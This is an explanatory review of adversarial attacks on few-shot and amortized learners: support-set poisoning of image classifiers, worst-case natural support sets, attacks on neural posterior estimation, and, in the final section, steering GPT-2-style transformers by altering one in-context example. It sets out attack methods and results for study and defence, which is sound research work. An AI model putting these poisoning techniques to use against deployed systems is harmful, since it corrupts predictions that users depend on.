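Oldewage and colleagues measured how much damage adversarial support poisoning (ASP) can do with barely visible changes to real photographs. Formal analysis leaves this open, showing only that an attacker with the model's weights can search for a damaging support set.

### The ASP experiment

The attacks targeted a model called Simple CNAPs, which adapts its features with FiLM layers and then classifies images by distance to the class means. The tasks came from META-DATASET, which combines ten image datasets as different as aircraft photographs and quick sketches, and from three additional datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs). Each task used a single dataset, with a random number of classes and of images per class.

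The attacker changes a fifth of the support images in every class, or about 100 of the 500 images in a support set. The perturbation budget is ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255, and PGD runs for 100 steps. At the chosen step size, 100 steps could move a pixel three times as far as the budget allows, so PGD could change direction and still reach the limit.

Each poisoned support set was tested first on the seed queries used to compute the attack and then on up to 50 other query sets that share no images with the seed set. The swap attack, which puts ordinary adversarial examples into the support set, was tested only on unseen queries. The table gives percentage accuracy over 500 tasks.

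| Dataset | Clean | ASP, seed queries | ASP, unseen queries | Swap, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| Birds | 71.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 50.6 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| Flowers | 89.1 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 78.7 |
| Traffic signs | 35.2 | 4.1 | 12.3 | 24.8 |
| MS COCO (everyday objects) | 44.1 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 29.2 |
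| MNIST | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 1.6 | 13.5 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 25.0 |

Because clean accuracy varies widely between datasets, Oldewage and colleagues compare attacks by the relative drop in accuracy, (clean − attacked)/clean. On ImageNet, ASP causes a drop of (52.2 − 14.8)/52.2 = 72% on unseen queries, while the swap attack causes a drop of (52.2 − 42.8)/52.2 = 18%. ASP causes the larger drop on all ten datasets. Average accuracy across them falls from 65.3% to 21.3% under ASP and to 51.2% under the swap attack.

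The traffic-sign row should be read with some caution. The paper says that the evaluation excluded traffic signs because the test split was too small, yet it reports a result for them. The clean accuracy in that row is about half of the 67.9% that the same model reached in ordinary testing.

The attack did the least harm on digits and sketches, probably because a change of 13 brightness levels is small compared with the contrast between their strong strokes and plain backgrounds.

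### Why seed queries suffer more than unseen ones

ASP reduces accuracy to 1.5% on the ImageNet seed queries but only to 14.8% on unseen queries. The attack overfits to the seed queries, much as a classifier can do better on its training images than on new ones. PGD raises the loss on one fixed set of seed images. Part of the perturbation works because of what those images share with the rest of their class, for instance by moving the class mean away from most of the class. Another part exploits quirks of the seed images that new queries don't share, such as a dog image that happens to lie close to the foxes.

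Most of the accuracy loss still carries over to unseen queries. On ImageNet, the attack lowers accuracy by 50.7 points on the seed queries and 37.4 points on unseen ones, or 74% as much. This share is highest for aircraft, at 91%, and lowest for MNIST, at 68%. A larger seed set would presumably narrow the gap, because the search could gain less from any one image.

### Is the attacked classifier worse than chance?

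Oldewage and colleagues state that their attacks can make predictions worse than chance. Random guessing is right 1/C of the time in a task with C classes, so the claim depends on the number of classes, which the paper doesn't report.

Two rows of the table show below-chance accuracy on the seed queries. The attacked model scored 0.0% on aircraft, which is below chance for any number of classes. It scored 1.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score at least 10% because there are only ten classes.

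The claim is harder to confirm for unseen queries, which matter more to a victim. The 14.8% accuracy on ImageNet is below chance only if tasks have six classes or fewer, the 13.5% on CIFAR-10 only if they have seven or fewer, and the 7.2% on aircraft only if they have 13 or fewer. On MNIST the claim is false, because the attacked model scored 68.9% and guessing would score at most 50%, in a task with two classes.

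The earlier attack by Xu and colleagues gives clearer evidence because it used tasks with exactly five classes, where chance is 20%. In their most damaging setting, a MAML model's accuracy fell from 63.3% on clean *mini*ImageNet tasks to 16.2% on test images that the attacker had neither altered nor used. Support attacks can therefore push accuracy on unseen queries below chance, but most of the results are better described as close to chance.

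### When the swap attack does just as well

ASP's advantage is largest when the attacker controls few images and can change them only slightly. Oldewage and colleagues also attacked the model on CIFAR-100 with larger perturbation budgets and control over more of the support set. The last row of the table below repeats the main experiment.

| Images changed | Budget ε | Clean | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
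| All | 1.0 | 52.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| All | 0.3 | 54.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Half | 0.3 | 54.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| A fifth | 0.05 | 53.5 | 7.7 | 25.0 |

At ε = 1.0 the attacker can give every pixel any value, which amounts to replacing the images. The two attacks then perform about equally, and their margins of error overlap. The attacker doesn't need to coordinate the images, because each one can be placed deep inside the wrong class on its own. When the attacker can change only a fifth of the images and has a small budget, the clean images keep each class mean near its correct position, and the few changes have to reinforce one another. The swap attack chooses each change separately, so some of the effects cancel.

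Differences of a few percentage points between the attacks probably mean little. Oldewage and colleagues report the half-poisoned setting again in a later comparison, where the swap attack left an accuracy of 10.9% instead of 6.6%, a larger gap than the stated margins of error (±1.1 and ±0.6) would suggest.

### The attack also works without the adaptation networks

If the weakness came from the learned adaptation, removing that adaptation should remove most of the weakness. Oldewage and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet, for another purpose, by switching off the FiLM layers. This leaves a fixed feature extractor followed by class means, so the support set affects the classifier only through averaging.

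With a budget of 0.1, ASP reduced this simpler model's accuracy from 54.1% to 16.0%, while the swap attack reduced it only to 50.9%. ASP therefore does serious damage, and still outperforms the swap attack, even when the model has no learned adaptation network. The main ImageNet experiment used half this budget, so the result doesn't show whether FiLM adaptation makes the attack easier.

In the same series, ASP with a budget of 0.3 reduced accuracy only from 52.1% to 20.1%. This is odd because an attacker with a larger budget can always make the smaller changes, so the best attack can't get weaker as the budget grows. Either the search missed the best attack or the sampled tasks differed in difficulty. If the search missed it, the true worst-case accuracy is below 20.1%, and other figures in the study could also be too high.

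Limited evidence suggests that other learners are similarly vulnerable. Oldewage and colleagues mention in one sentence that they also attacked MAML, Prototypical Networks and the original CNAPs "with similar outcomes", but give no figures. An earlier workshop paper, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021), also describes a significant loss of accuracy on a variety of few-shot algorithms. MAML adapts by gradient descent and Prototypical Networks by averaging, so if both fail in a similar way to CNAPs, the main cause can't be CNAPs' use of a network to output task parameters.

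A narrower claim, that amortization can reduce the computation an attack needs, is easier to defend. The thesis *Advances in Meta-Learning, Robustness, and Second-Order Optimisation in Deep Learning*, which includes the work on colluding sets, describes these sets as "especially easy to compute" for amortized learners whose adaptation step is differentiable. A learner that takes more computation to attack may still be just as fragile.

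### The earlier attack on MAML, SNAIL and Prototypical Networks

The best figures for MAML come from Xu and colleagues' September 2020 attack, often called Meta-Attack. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks, so the support set had 25 images, and limited the attacker's changes to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on *mini*ImageNet. They used the clean support images as the seed queries.

The attacker also has to decide which images to change. Trying every set of ten out of 25 would take more than three million runs of the PGD search, so Xu and colleagues choose greedily. They run the search on each image alone and keep the image that raises the loss most. They then try each remaining image together with those already chosen, again keep the one that raises the loss most, and repeat this step until they reach the limit. Choosing ten images this way takes 205 runs.

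The table shows the accuracy of MAML on *mini*ImageNet, in per cent, when it takes one, five or ten gradient steps to adapt.

| Images changed, of 25 | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| 10, random noise | 62.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Random changes within the same budget lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so the damage depends on the direction of the change, not merely its presence. With ten images changed, MAML's accuracy was 23.4%, slightly below the 27.5% of a network that started from random weights and took the same number of steps on clean images, so the attack had cancelled the benefit of meta-training. These averages cover only tasks on which MAML's accuracy was above 55% before the attack, because Xu and colleagues saw no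 point in attacking a model that had already failed.

More gradient steps made the attack less effective. With five images changed, accuracy was 25.6% after one step and 40.6% after ten. The results in the table don't show whether the learner became more robust or the attack became weaker. A learner might become more robust as its adaptation gets closer to ordinary training. The attack might become weaker because the attacker has to differentiate through every step, which makes the search harder.

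Classifiers again resisted attack better on handwritten characters. On Omniglot, a dataset of characters from many alphabets, Xu and colleagues allowed the attack a much larger budget of about 77 brightness levels. MAML still scored between 61% and 64% with ten images changed, down from at least 99%.

The experiments also tested whether changing images of one class could spoil recognition of another. This worked against MAML, especially when it adapted with a single gradient step, and against SNAIL, the attention-based learner. It had almost no effect on Prototypical Networks, because they compute each class mean only from that class's own images. Changing images of the target class itself still greatly impaired recognition of that class. All of these learners are vulnerable, but how far the damage spreads depends on what each one shares between classes.

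Meta-Attack came two years before the 2022 study that Oldewage and colleagues believed to be the first of its kind, and it also optimizes the images jointly through the adaptation step. The two groups may well have worked independently, since a 2021 paper on natural support images cites both Meta-Attack and a 2020 manuscript by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner. The 2022 study added the swap baseline, a much larger and more varied set of tasks, and a direct comparison of seed and unseen queries.

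In the same period Tan and colleagues also attacked RelationNet, which trains a small network to judge how similar two images are, and the Cross-Attention Network, which weights the parts of a support image and a query by their relevance to each other. They found that if the model adapts to all but one of the poisoned images of a class, it usually assigns the remaining one to the right class but mislabels genuine images of that class, so the poisoned images have moved together, as one would expect of a colluding set.

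More recent work treats ASP as the standard attack. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate the threat to few-shot classifiers built on CLIP, a large model trained to match images with captions, and proposes a defence. The white-box accuracy figures given here come from much smaller networks, such as an 18-layer ResNet and a four-layer convolutional network, and may not hold for classifiers built on larger models.

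### Ordinary photographs can do the same damage

An attacker may not have to alter any images. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for support sets of unaltered, correctly labelled photographs that produce a bad classifier when a system adapts to them. In 5-way tasks, accuracy ranged from 4% to 95% depending on the support set.

For each task, every class is split into 400 candidate support images and 200 queries. In the 1-shot case, the search begins with a random image from each class. It tries all 400 candidates for the first class while the other four images stay the same, adapts the model to each combination, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest accuracy. It then does the same for each of the other classes in turn, making three passes through all the classes in total.

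One of their tasks had the classes snail, red pepper, bed, plain and telephone. Accuracy was 73.5% with the first snail image they tried and 53.8% with the worst. With that worst snail image kept, the worst red pepper image lowered accuracy to 37%. After one pass through the five classes, accuracy was 2.9%.

A full search takes about 6,000 adaptations, whereas testing every possible combination would take roughly ten trillion. The search can miss the worst combination because it changes only one image at a time. It uses no gradients, so anyone who can submit support sets and count the errors could run it without seeing the model's weights. The reported accuracy comes from the same queries that guided the search, which makes it comparable to ASP's seed-query score. Overfitting to those queries should be mild, though, since each task has 1,000 of them and the search can only choose among existing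 images.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six learners. Meta-Curvature is a variant of MAML, and R2D2 and MetaOptNet fit a standard linear classifier to the support images' features. One version of MetaOptNet uses ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and the other uses a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The table gives each learner's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100.

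| Learner | 1-shot worst | 1-shot average | 1-shot best | 10-shot worst | 10-shot average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.9 | 56.5 | 80.0 | 26.3 | 70.9 |
| Meta-Curvature | 4.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 17.0 | 70.6 |
| Prototypical Networks | 5.1 | 63.8 | 84.9 | 27.3 | 83.0 |
| R2D2 | 6.1 | 68.9 | 86.6 | 29.3 | 85.7 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge | 5.2 | 71.2 | 87.4 | 32.1 | 86.8 |
| MetaOptNet, SVM | 5.3 | 70.8 | 87.7 | 22.2 | 87.1 |

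With one image per class, every learner's worst-case accuracy is far below the 20% expected from guessing. None of the six has a network like VERSA's that outputs classifier weights, and ridge regression and SVMs are much older than meta-learning. The experiment therefore shows that extreme sensitivity to the support set doesn't require a learned map from examples to classifier. Meta-training may still contribute, because the learners' feature extractors are trained for few-shot tasks.

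The size of the support set affects worst-case accuracy more than the choice of learner does. Averaged over the six learners, worst-case accuracy rises from 5.4% with one image per class to 14.7% with five and 25.7% with ten. Part of the increase may be because the search has to choose 50 images in the 10-shot case and could more easily miss the worst combination.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the damaging images are not just outliers or labelling mistakes. Most of those they show look like ordinary members of their class, and in the 10-shot setting the search has to find ten different ones per class. In one 1-shot task, 3,335 of the 3,991 combinations that the search tried gave less than 50% accuracy. There are therefore many bad combinations, but this proportion is a poor estimate of how common they are, because the search was heading towards bad ones. The averages in the table are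 a better guide to the accuracy a random choice would give, and Agarwal and colleagues say that such examples are not prevalent.

### Wide margins and few examples

The features in these tasks separate the classes well. In the snail task, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy, while the worst single images gave 2.9% with the same features. Agarwal and colleagues therefore try to explain the low accuracy by the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class.

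A few-shot classifier can fail on a separable task even when its support examples are genuine members of their classes. Suppose each image has two features. The first is always −1 for class A and +1 for class B. The second varies evenly between −3 and 3 in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. The classifier draws its boundary halfway between the two support examples. If A's example is at (−1, 0) and B's is at (1, 0), the boundary is a vertical line and accuracy is 100%. If they are instead at (−1, 3) and (1, −3), the boundary tilts until the classifier relies mostly on the second feature, and accuracy falls to 56%. If the classes were 20 apart on the first feature instead of 2, accuracy would stay at 100% with the same second-feature values.

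In a real network, an example can be unrepresentative in many more directions. Agarwal and colleagues' feature vectors have 2,560 dimensions. Their theorem concerns two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction, and a classifier whose boundary lies halfway between one random example from each class. If the length of μ is (d + √(2dt) + 2t)σ for some t > 0, then with probability at least (1 − e^(−t))² the error rate is at most Φ(−d − √(2dt) − 2t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This bound is practically zero for large d. The classifier is therefore robust to the choice of examples if the separation between the classes grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

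That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A random draw from such a Gaussian lies about σ√d from its class mean, which is roughly 51σ in 2,560 dimensions. The geometric argument in the proof still works if the means are a few times that distance from the midpoint, whereas the theorem requires more than 2,560σ. Even the smaller distance is much more than a classifier with plenty of data needs, so the qualitative explanation holds. It also fits the one setting in which Agarwal and colleagues' search failed. On a training task for a model trained on worst-case support images, the classes formed the tightest and most widely separated clusters, and the worst support set the search found still gave 99.4% accuracy.

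### Whether "adversarial" is the right word

These results suggest that support attacks may not depend on perturbed pixels. An attacker who can choose which genuine photographs to upload might do as much harm as one who alters them. A check for tampering would find nothing, and a reviewer would see correctly labelled photographs of snails and peppers.

But the natural and altered support sets differ in how much of the set the attacker controls. Agarwal and colleagues' search chooses every image from hundreds of candidates, whereas ASP alters as few as a fifth of the images it is given. The experiments don't show how much damage an attacker could do by choosing only a fifth of the images and drawing the rest at random. Averaging over the other four fifths would probably limit the damage, since a genuine photograph can be only so unrepresentative of its class.

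In both cases, finding the damaging set takes a deliberate search. Random noise barely affects MAML, and random support images give the ordinary average accuracy. An owner who picks the support images at random from a large, trustworthy collection is therefore well protected against bad natural sets, but has no protection against ASP if the attacker can alter the images afterward.

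## Attacks on amortized Bayesian inference, where the right answer can be computed

When a poisoned support set ruins an image classifier, it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from the learned adaptation step. The altered images are different evidence, and no rule fixes which classifier they ought to produce. Bayesian inference does have such a rule. Given a prior p(θ) over a simulator's parameters and a likelihood p(x | θ), which says how probable the data x are under each setting of those parameters, Bayes' theorem fixes the correct posterior for any data, including data that an attacker has changed by δ:

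p(θ | x + δ) = p(x + δ | θ) p(θ) / p(x + δ)

If this exact posterior barely moves but the network's estimate changes completely, the network is wrong. If both move by the same amount, the network has worked correctly and the attacker has changed what the data imply.

An attacker who alters the data can move the exact posterior a long way. Suppose θ has a standard normal prior and an instrument measures it with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The posterior then has a standard deviation of just under 0.1. Raising the reading by 0.1 shifts the exact posterior by about one posterior standard deviation, and raising it by 1 shifts the posterior by about ten. A perfect inference network would reproduce both shifts.

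### The attack and the weakest direction

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, attacked neural posterior estimation (NPE), in which a trained network maps an observation x to an estimated posterior q(θ | x). The attacker looks for the change that moves the network's answer furthest:

max over δ of D_KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

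D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(θ | x) − log q(θ | x + δ) over parameters drawn from q(θ | x). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the second gives little probability to parameters that are likely under the first. In these experiments ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ, so ε limits the total change to the observation, whereas in the image attacks ε limited the change to each pixel.

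Gloeckler and colleagues solve this problem with 200 steps of projected gradient descent. Their main networks are normalizing flows, which reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. The KL divergence has no convenient formula for these flows, so each step estimates it from five random draws.

For small changes there is a useful approximation. The KL divergence is zero at δ = 0 and is never negative, so it has no slope there, and its leading term is quadratic:

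D_KL ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ, where I = E[ ∇_x log q(θ | x) ∇_x log q(θ | x)ᵀ ]

The expectation is over θ drawn from q(θ | x). The matrix I is the Fisher information of the estimate with respect to the observation. The gradient inside it measures how quickly the estimated probability of a given θ changes with each data value.

The eigenvectors of I are perpendicular directions in which an attacker can push the observation, and each eigenvalue λ measures how fast the estimate changes along its direction. A push of length ε along an eigenvector produces a divergence of about ½λε², so for a given length, the attacker does best to push entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the single-reading example, I is about 99, so the formula gives a divergence of about 0.5 for a shift of 0.1 and about 50 for a shift of 1.

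### Six simulators, with random noise as a control

Gloeckler and colleagues tested the attack on six tasks that they chose for their high-dimensional data, which might give an attacker more options.

| Task | Unknown parameters | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian model | 10 | 10 values |
| SIR epidemic (susceptible, infected, recovered) | 2 | Infections at 50 times |
| Lotka–Volterra (predators and prey) | 4 | Both populations at 50 times |
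| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | 7 | Voltage at 200 times |
| Handwritten digits from an image generator | 3 | 784 pixels |
| Spatial SIR epidemic | 2 | A 30 × 30 map of infections |

For each task, they trained a network on 100,000 simulations and then attacked 10,000 new observations. As a control, they added random noise of the same length to each observation. The budgets ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. Each budget covers the whole observation, so the average change to each value is smaller than the budget. In the digit task, a budget of 1 allows an average change of about 0.009 per pixel, while the simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

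Targeted changes moved the estimated posterior further than random changes did in every task and at every budget. In all but the linear Gaussian task, the KL divergence was several orders of magnitude larger.

An exact posterior would show a gap too, so this one is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear model with three parameters and 784 pixels, at most three independent directions in the image carry information about the parameters. Random noise puts on average 3/784 of its squared length into those directions, so the best attack on the exact posterior would beat random noise by a factor of at least 261. The digit generator isn't linear, but the same reasoning should roughly hold for small changes.

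The same reasoning may also explain why the linear Gaussian task was the exception. It has ten parameters and ten data values, and each value depends on a different parameter, so nearly every direction is informative. With the task's coefficients and noise level, random noise should on average move the exact posterior almost 90% as far, in KL divergence, as the worst possible change.

Strong attacks also concentrated the estimated posteriors around the wrong parameters. If an estimate is well calibrated, a region that holds 90% of its probability contains the true parameters about 90% of the time. Under these attacks, such regions missed the true parameters far too often. But an exact posterior can also fail this test, for example if an attacker raises the single reading by 1.

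Better evidence comes from running the simulator on parameters drawn from the attacked estimate. The simulated data matched neither the original observation nor the altered one. The original parameters still produce data close to both, so an exact posterior would probably not favour parameters that fit both badly.

### Comparing the network with the exact posterior

The likelihood can be calculated for the SIR, Lotka–Volterra and digit tasks. Gloeckler and colleagues could therefore approximate the exact posterior for the altered data with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that draws samples by evaluating the likelihood many times for each observation. They ran 100 parallel chains from different starting points, then used the results to build a better sampler for the final draws.

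In the digit example they show, the attack left the exact posterior almost unchanged but moved the network's estimate far away from it. They describe a similar pattern for Lotka–Volterra. They also measured the distance between the network's estimate and the MCMC result on 100 randomly chosen pairs of clean and altered observations. The estimate and the MCMC result agreed fairly well on clean data and much less well on altered data.

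This comparison is the most direct evidence that a learned inference procedure can add a weakness of its own. The network and MCMC use the same prior, likelihood and altered data, but only the network's answer depends on what it learned from simulations. However, the comparison covers only 100 pairs, compared with 10,000 attacks in the main experiment, and MCMC only approximates the correct answer.

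The exact posterior for the linear Gaussian task has a formula, so no sampling is needed. An attack can move this posterior by at most ½λε², where λ is the largest eigenvalue. When the networks had enough training simulations, attacks moved the estimates of most of them by close to this limit. When they had too few, attacks could move the estimates much further. In this task, a well-trained network is therefore about as stable as the exact posterior, and the extra fragility comes from poorly learning the map from data to posterior. The digit network was still fragile after 100,000 simulations, presumably because the map from 784 pixels to a posterior is much harder to learn.

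The largest test used a simulator of the pyloric network, a small circuit of nerve cells that produces a rhythm in the crab *Cancer borealis*. The simulator has 31 parameters: eight membrane conductances for each of three neurons, and one parameter for each of seven synapses. Each observation is three voltage traces of 800 points each. Gloeckler and colleagues ran eight million simulations and kept the 750,000 that were physiologically plausible. After an attack, the estimated posterior was very different and overconfident, and simulations from it no longer resembled the recording. This mismatch is the evidence of error, because there is no MCMC comparison for this simulator.

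### Could the altered data be impossible under the simulator?

A rival explanation is model misspecification, which means that the data could not plausibly have come from the simulator. With a flexible enough network and unlimited simulations, NPE is guaranteed to learn the exact posterior for every observation the simulator can produce, but training doesn't determine its answer for other observations. An attack might work simply by pushing the observation outside the range the simulator can produce.

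This partly explains the SIR results. In one altered epidemic, infections rose again after falling almost to zero, which the simulator cannot reproduce. Noise can't account for the rise either, because the log-normal noise in this task multiplies the number of infections by a random factor, so it is tiny when there are few infections.

Log-normal noise also makes the exact posterior very sensitive to changes in small counts. For example, raising a late value from 0.001 to 0.021 fits within the smallest attack budget for this task, but it multiplies the value by 21, a change of about 15 standard deviations of the noise on a logarithmic scale. MCMC confirmed that the attacks substantially changed the exact SIR posterior. The network also inferred the new posterior incorrectly, often giving answers that looked arbitrary to Gloeckler and colleagues.

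Misspecification is a poor explanation for the results on the other tasks. On the digit task, the exact posterior hardly changed. The attacks also differed considerably between networks trained for the same simulator, but an observation the simulator cannot produce is equally impossible for all of them. Some of the most vulnerable SIR observations came from parameter regions with plenty of training data, not only from unusual values for which the network had seen few examples.

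The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because Gaussian noise makes every observation possible in principle, including many that would never turn up in 100,000 simulations. As *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes, the training objective averages over data simulated with parameters from the prior, so it does little to prevent large errors on such rare observations.

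### The same errors without an attacker

If networks are unreliable on rare data, ordinary observations should sometimes cause the same errors, and recent work finds that they do. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) tests standard NPE on a model simple enough for an exact answer. The model has ten parameters with standard normal priors, and each observed value is one parameter plus noise with variance 1. For an observation x, the exact posterior has mean x/2 and variance ½.

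The network was trained on 1,024 simulations and then given observations increasingly far from the prior mean of zero. Once the observed values reached about 2, the variance of its estimate fell almost to zero, although the correct standard deviation was still about 0.7.

These observations are not very extreme, and it is hard to call them impossible. Each simulated value has a variance of 2, and about 3% of simulated datasets would lie at least as far from the centre as one with all ten values equal to 2. The network would have been trained on roughly 30 datasets that far out, which may be too few to learn from because they are scattered over many directions in a ten-dimensional space.

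Mishra and colleagues found similar errors on real data. They modelled yearly changes in air passenger traffic from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019, and compared NPE with Stan, a standard program for MCMC. The NPE estimates were highly inaccurate for many countries. The network again had only 1,024 training simulations, which may explain part of the error.

A third test used 32,768 simulations of the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. When the parameters that generated the test data were shifted to an average of two standard deviations below the training mean, simulations from the estimated posterior no longer matched the observed voltages.

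Mishra and colleagues argue that an unlimited number of simulations would in theory solve this problem, but that with any finite number the estimate can be arbitrarily bad outside the region the simulations cover. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, similarly attribute NPE's weakness to its dependence on the training distribution.

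These failures make the attacks less surprising. An attacker can use gradients to find an observation that the network already handles badly, without having to create a new kind of error. The attacks also show that such an observation can be very close to one the network handles well.

### Outliers mislead exact Bayesian inference too

A false reading far from the others is a different problem, because it can mislead a correct Bayesian calculation. Suppose 100 readings of an unknown quantity have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is very broad. The posterior mean is then close to the average of the readings, and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.1. If an attacker moves one reading by 50, the average moves by 0.5, or five posterior standard deviations. If the attacker moves every reading by 0.01, the average moves by 0.01, or a tenth of a posterior standard deviation.

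*Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about outliers in neural likelihood estimation (NLE). NLE trains a network, q(x | θ), to approximate the likelihood, then applies Bayes' theorem to the observed data, usually with MCMC. It is only partly amortized, since each new dataset needs its own MCMC run.

The theorem considers what happens when a small share s of the data moves to a single point x_c, which can be as far away as the attacker likes. The influence of x_c is the rate at which the posterior density at θ changes as s rises from zero. Working out this derivative gives

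influence = n π(θ) ( h(θ) − h̄ ), where h(θ) = log q(x_c | θ) − ℓ(θ)

Here n is the number of data points, π(θ) the current posterior density, ℓ(θ) the average log-likelihood of the existing data, and h̄ the average of h over the posterior. By the theorem, the influence has no upper limit, so even a tiny share of contamination can have an arbitrarily large effect.

A Gaussian likelihood with mean θ and variance σ² shows why. For two parameter values θ and θ′, the difference log q(x_c | θ) − log q(x_c | θ′) contains the term (θ − θ′)x_c/σ². This term grows without limit as x_c moves away, so a single point far enough away can outweigh any amount of ordinary evidence.

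As stated, the theorem assumes only that the log-likelihoods of the observed data have a finite average size under the posterior, which seems too weak. A Student's t likelihood with a fixed spread can meet this condition even though its heavy tails bound the influence of a distant point. The conclusion should still hold for densities with Gaussian tails that depend on θ, the kind that the networks in Bharti and colleagues' experiments produce.

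The theorem doesn't show that learning the likelihood causes the weakness. If the network learned a Gaussian likelihood perfectly, NLE would return the exact Bayesian posterior and would be just as vulnerable to outliers. Bharti and colleagues note that outliers can arbitrarily bias the standard Bayesian posterior. Similarly, a false label could control the least squares prediction whether or not a model had learned the rule from data.

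Whether an answer counts as wrong also depends on what it is for. Elsemüller and colleagues distinguish the exact posterior for the observed data from the posterior for the data as they would have been without contamination. Gloeckler and colleagues use MCMC to test for the first, the exact posterior given the altered data. Someone with a faulty instrument usually wants the second, which exact Bayesian inference won't supply unless the model allows for faults.

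Bharti and colleagues compared inference on contaminated data with the posterior from clean data. In one experiment, they drew 100 readings from the g-and-k distribution, a flexible four-parameter family, and shifted about a tenth of them down by 50. NLE overestimated the spread of the data, and its 95% regions missed the true parameters in all 20 runs. This is a severe failure for a user, but without a comparison with exact inference on the same contaminated data, we can't tell whether the learned likelihood made the damage worse.

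## Experiments on transformers that learn from examples in their input

A transformer that reads labelled examples and then predicts a query's label performs an adaptation step, even though it never outputs ψ. Each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every example position. It compares the query's position with the keys to give each example a weight, then sums the values using those weights. In a GPT-2-style model, no position can draw on later ones, and the query comes last, so the examples' keys and values can't depend on it. A program could compute them once, store them and reuse them for every later query. The stored keys and values therefore serve as ψ, and the forward pass over the examples is g. This ψ grows with the number of examples, unlike the ψ of CNAPs or VERSA.

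### Steering a GPT-2-style regressor

Theorem 4.1 shows that an attacker can fully control a one-layer linear transformer by replacing one example. To test whether ordinary transformers are as easy to control, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on the same kind of regression task, with 20-dimensional inputs, 40 examples and noiseless labels y = w·x. Their main model has 8 layers and 6.4 million parameters.

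The attacker wants the model to return a chosen value y_bad for one known query. In the hardest setting, y_bad is the answer that a different weight vector, perpendicular to w, would give. The attacker picks k of the 40 examples at random, sets their features, their labels or both to zero, and runs 100 steps of gradient descent on those numbers through the whole network. Anwar and colleagues measure success by the targeted attack error, averaged over B prompts:

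targeted attack error = (1/B) Σ (ŷ − y_bad)²

An error near zero means the attacker controls the output. They also report the squared distance from the true answer, but this can be large even when the attacker cannot control the prediction's value.

Changing the features of a single example was enough to bring the targeted error close to zero. Attacks that changed only labels usually had to alter several examples, whereas changing one label is enough against the linear transformer. Changing both features and labels worked slightly better than changing features alone.

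The weaker result for labels may reflect a slow search rather than a model that resists false labels. Gradient search also did poorly when it changed one label to attack least squares, where simple algebra guarantees that a suitable label exists. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, a typical label enters the least-squares prediction with a coefficient of about 0.16. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent would therefore close only about 40% of the gap to the target.

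Slow search is a less likely explanation for the transformer, because Anwar and colleagues tuned the learning rates for that attack. The architecture may matter more. GPT-2 rescales the vector at each position before attention uses it, so increasing a label beyond some size probably makes little difference. An attacker can also change the features in 20 directions but a label in only one.

In principle, the model had enough information to ignore a single altered example. Twenty noiseless examples normally determine w exactly, so the 39 clean ones fit a single linear function that the altered one doesn't fit. But, as with the linear transformer, training on exact labels didn't reward detecting false ones. A context with one false example has probability zero under the training tasks, so exact Bayesian inference for those tasks doesn't define an answer for it.

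When Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares with the same kind of search, it was roughly as vulnerable as the transformer. The learned rule is therefore not obviously more vulnerable than least squares, though attacks they computed on the transformers suggested some weaknesses that least squares lacks.

Adding layers did not consistently protect models of up to 16 layers. Li and colleagues found that depth helped, but against a much weaker attacker, who repeats one fixed example instead of computing a new attack for each model. Their models could also use a memorized average direction, which doesn't help in the regression tasks here because their weight vectors average to zero.

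Anwar and colleagues found that models trained and tested on longer contexts were harder to steer only when the number of altered examples stayed fixed. When the attacker could alter a fixed proportion of the examples, these models were about as easy to steer as models with shorter contexts. A simple average has the same property, since two false values in 80 shift it as much as one in 40.

As in Theorem 4.1, the change can be any size, so the altered example could look absurd to a reviewer. Anwar and colleagues also measured the damage only on the query the attacker targeted, which leaves open how much one altered example worsens predictions for other queries.

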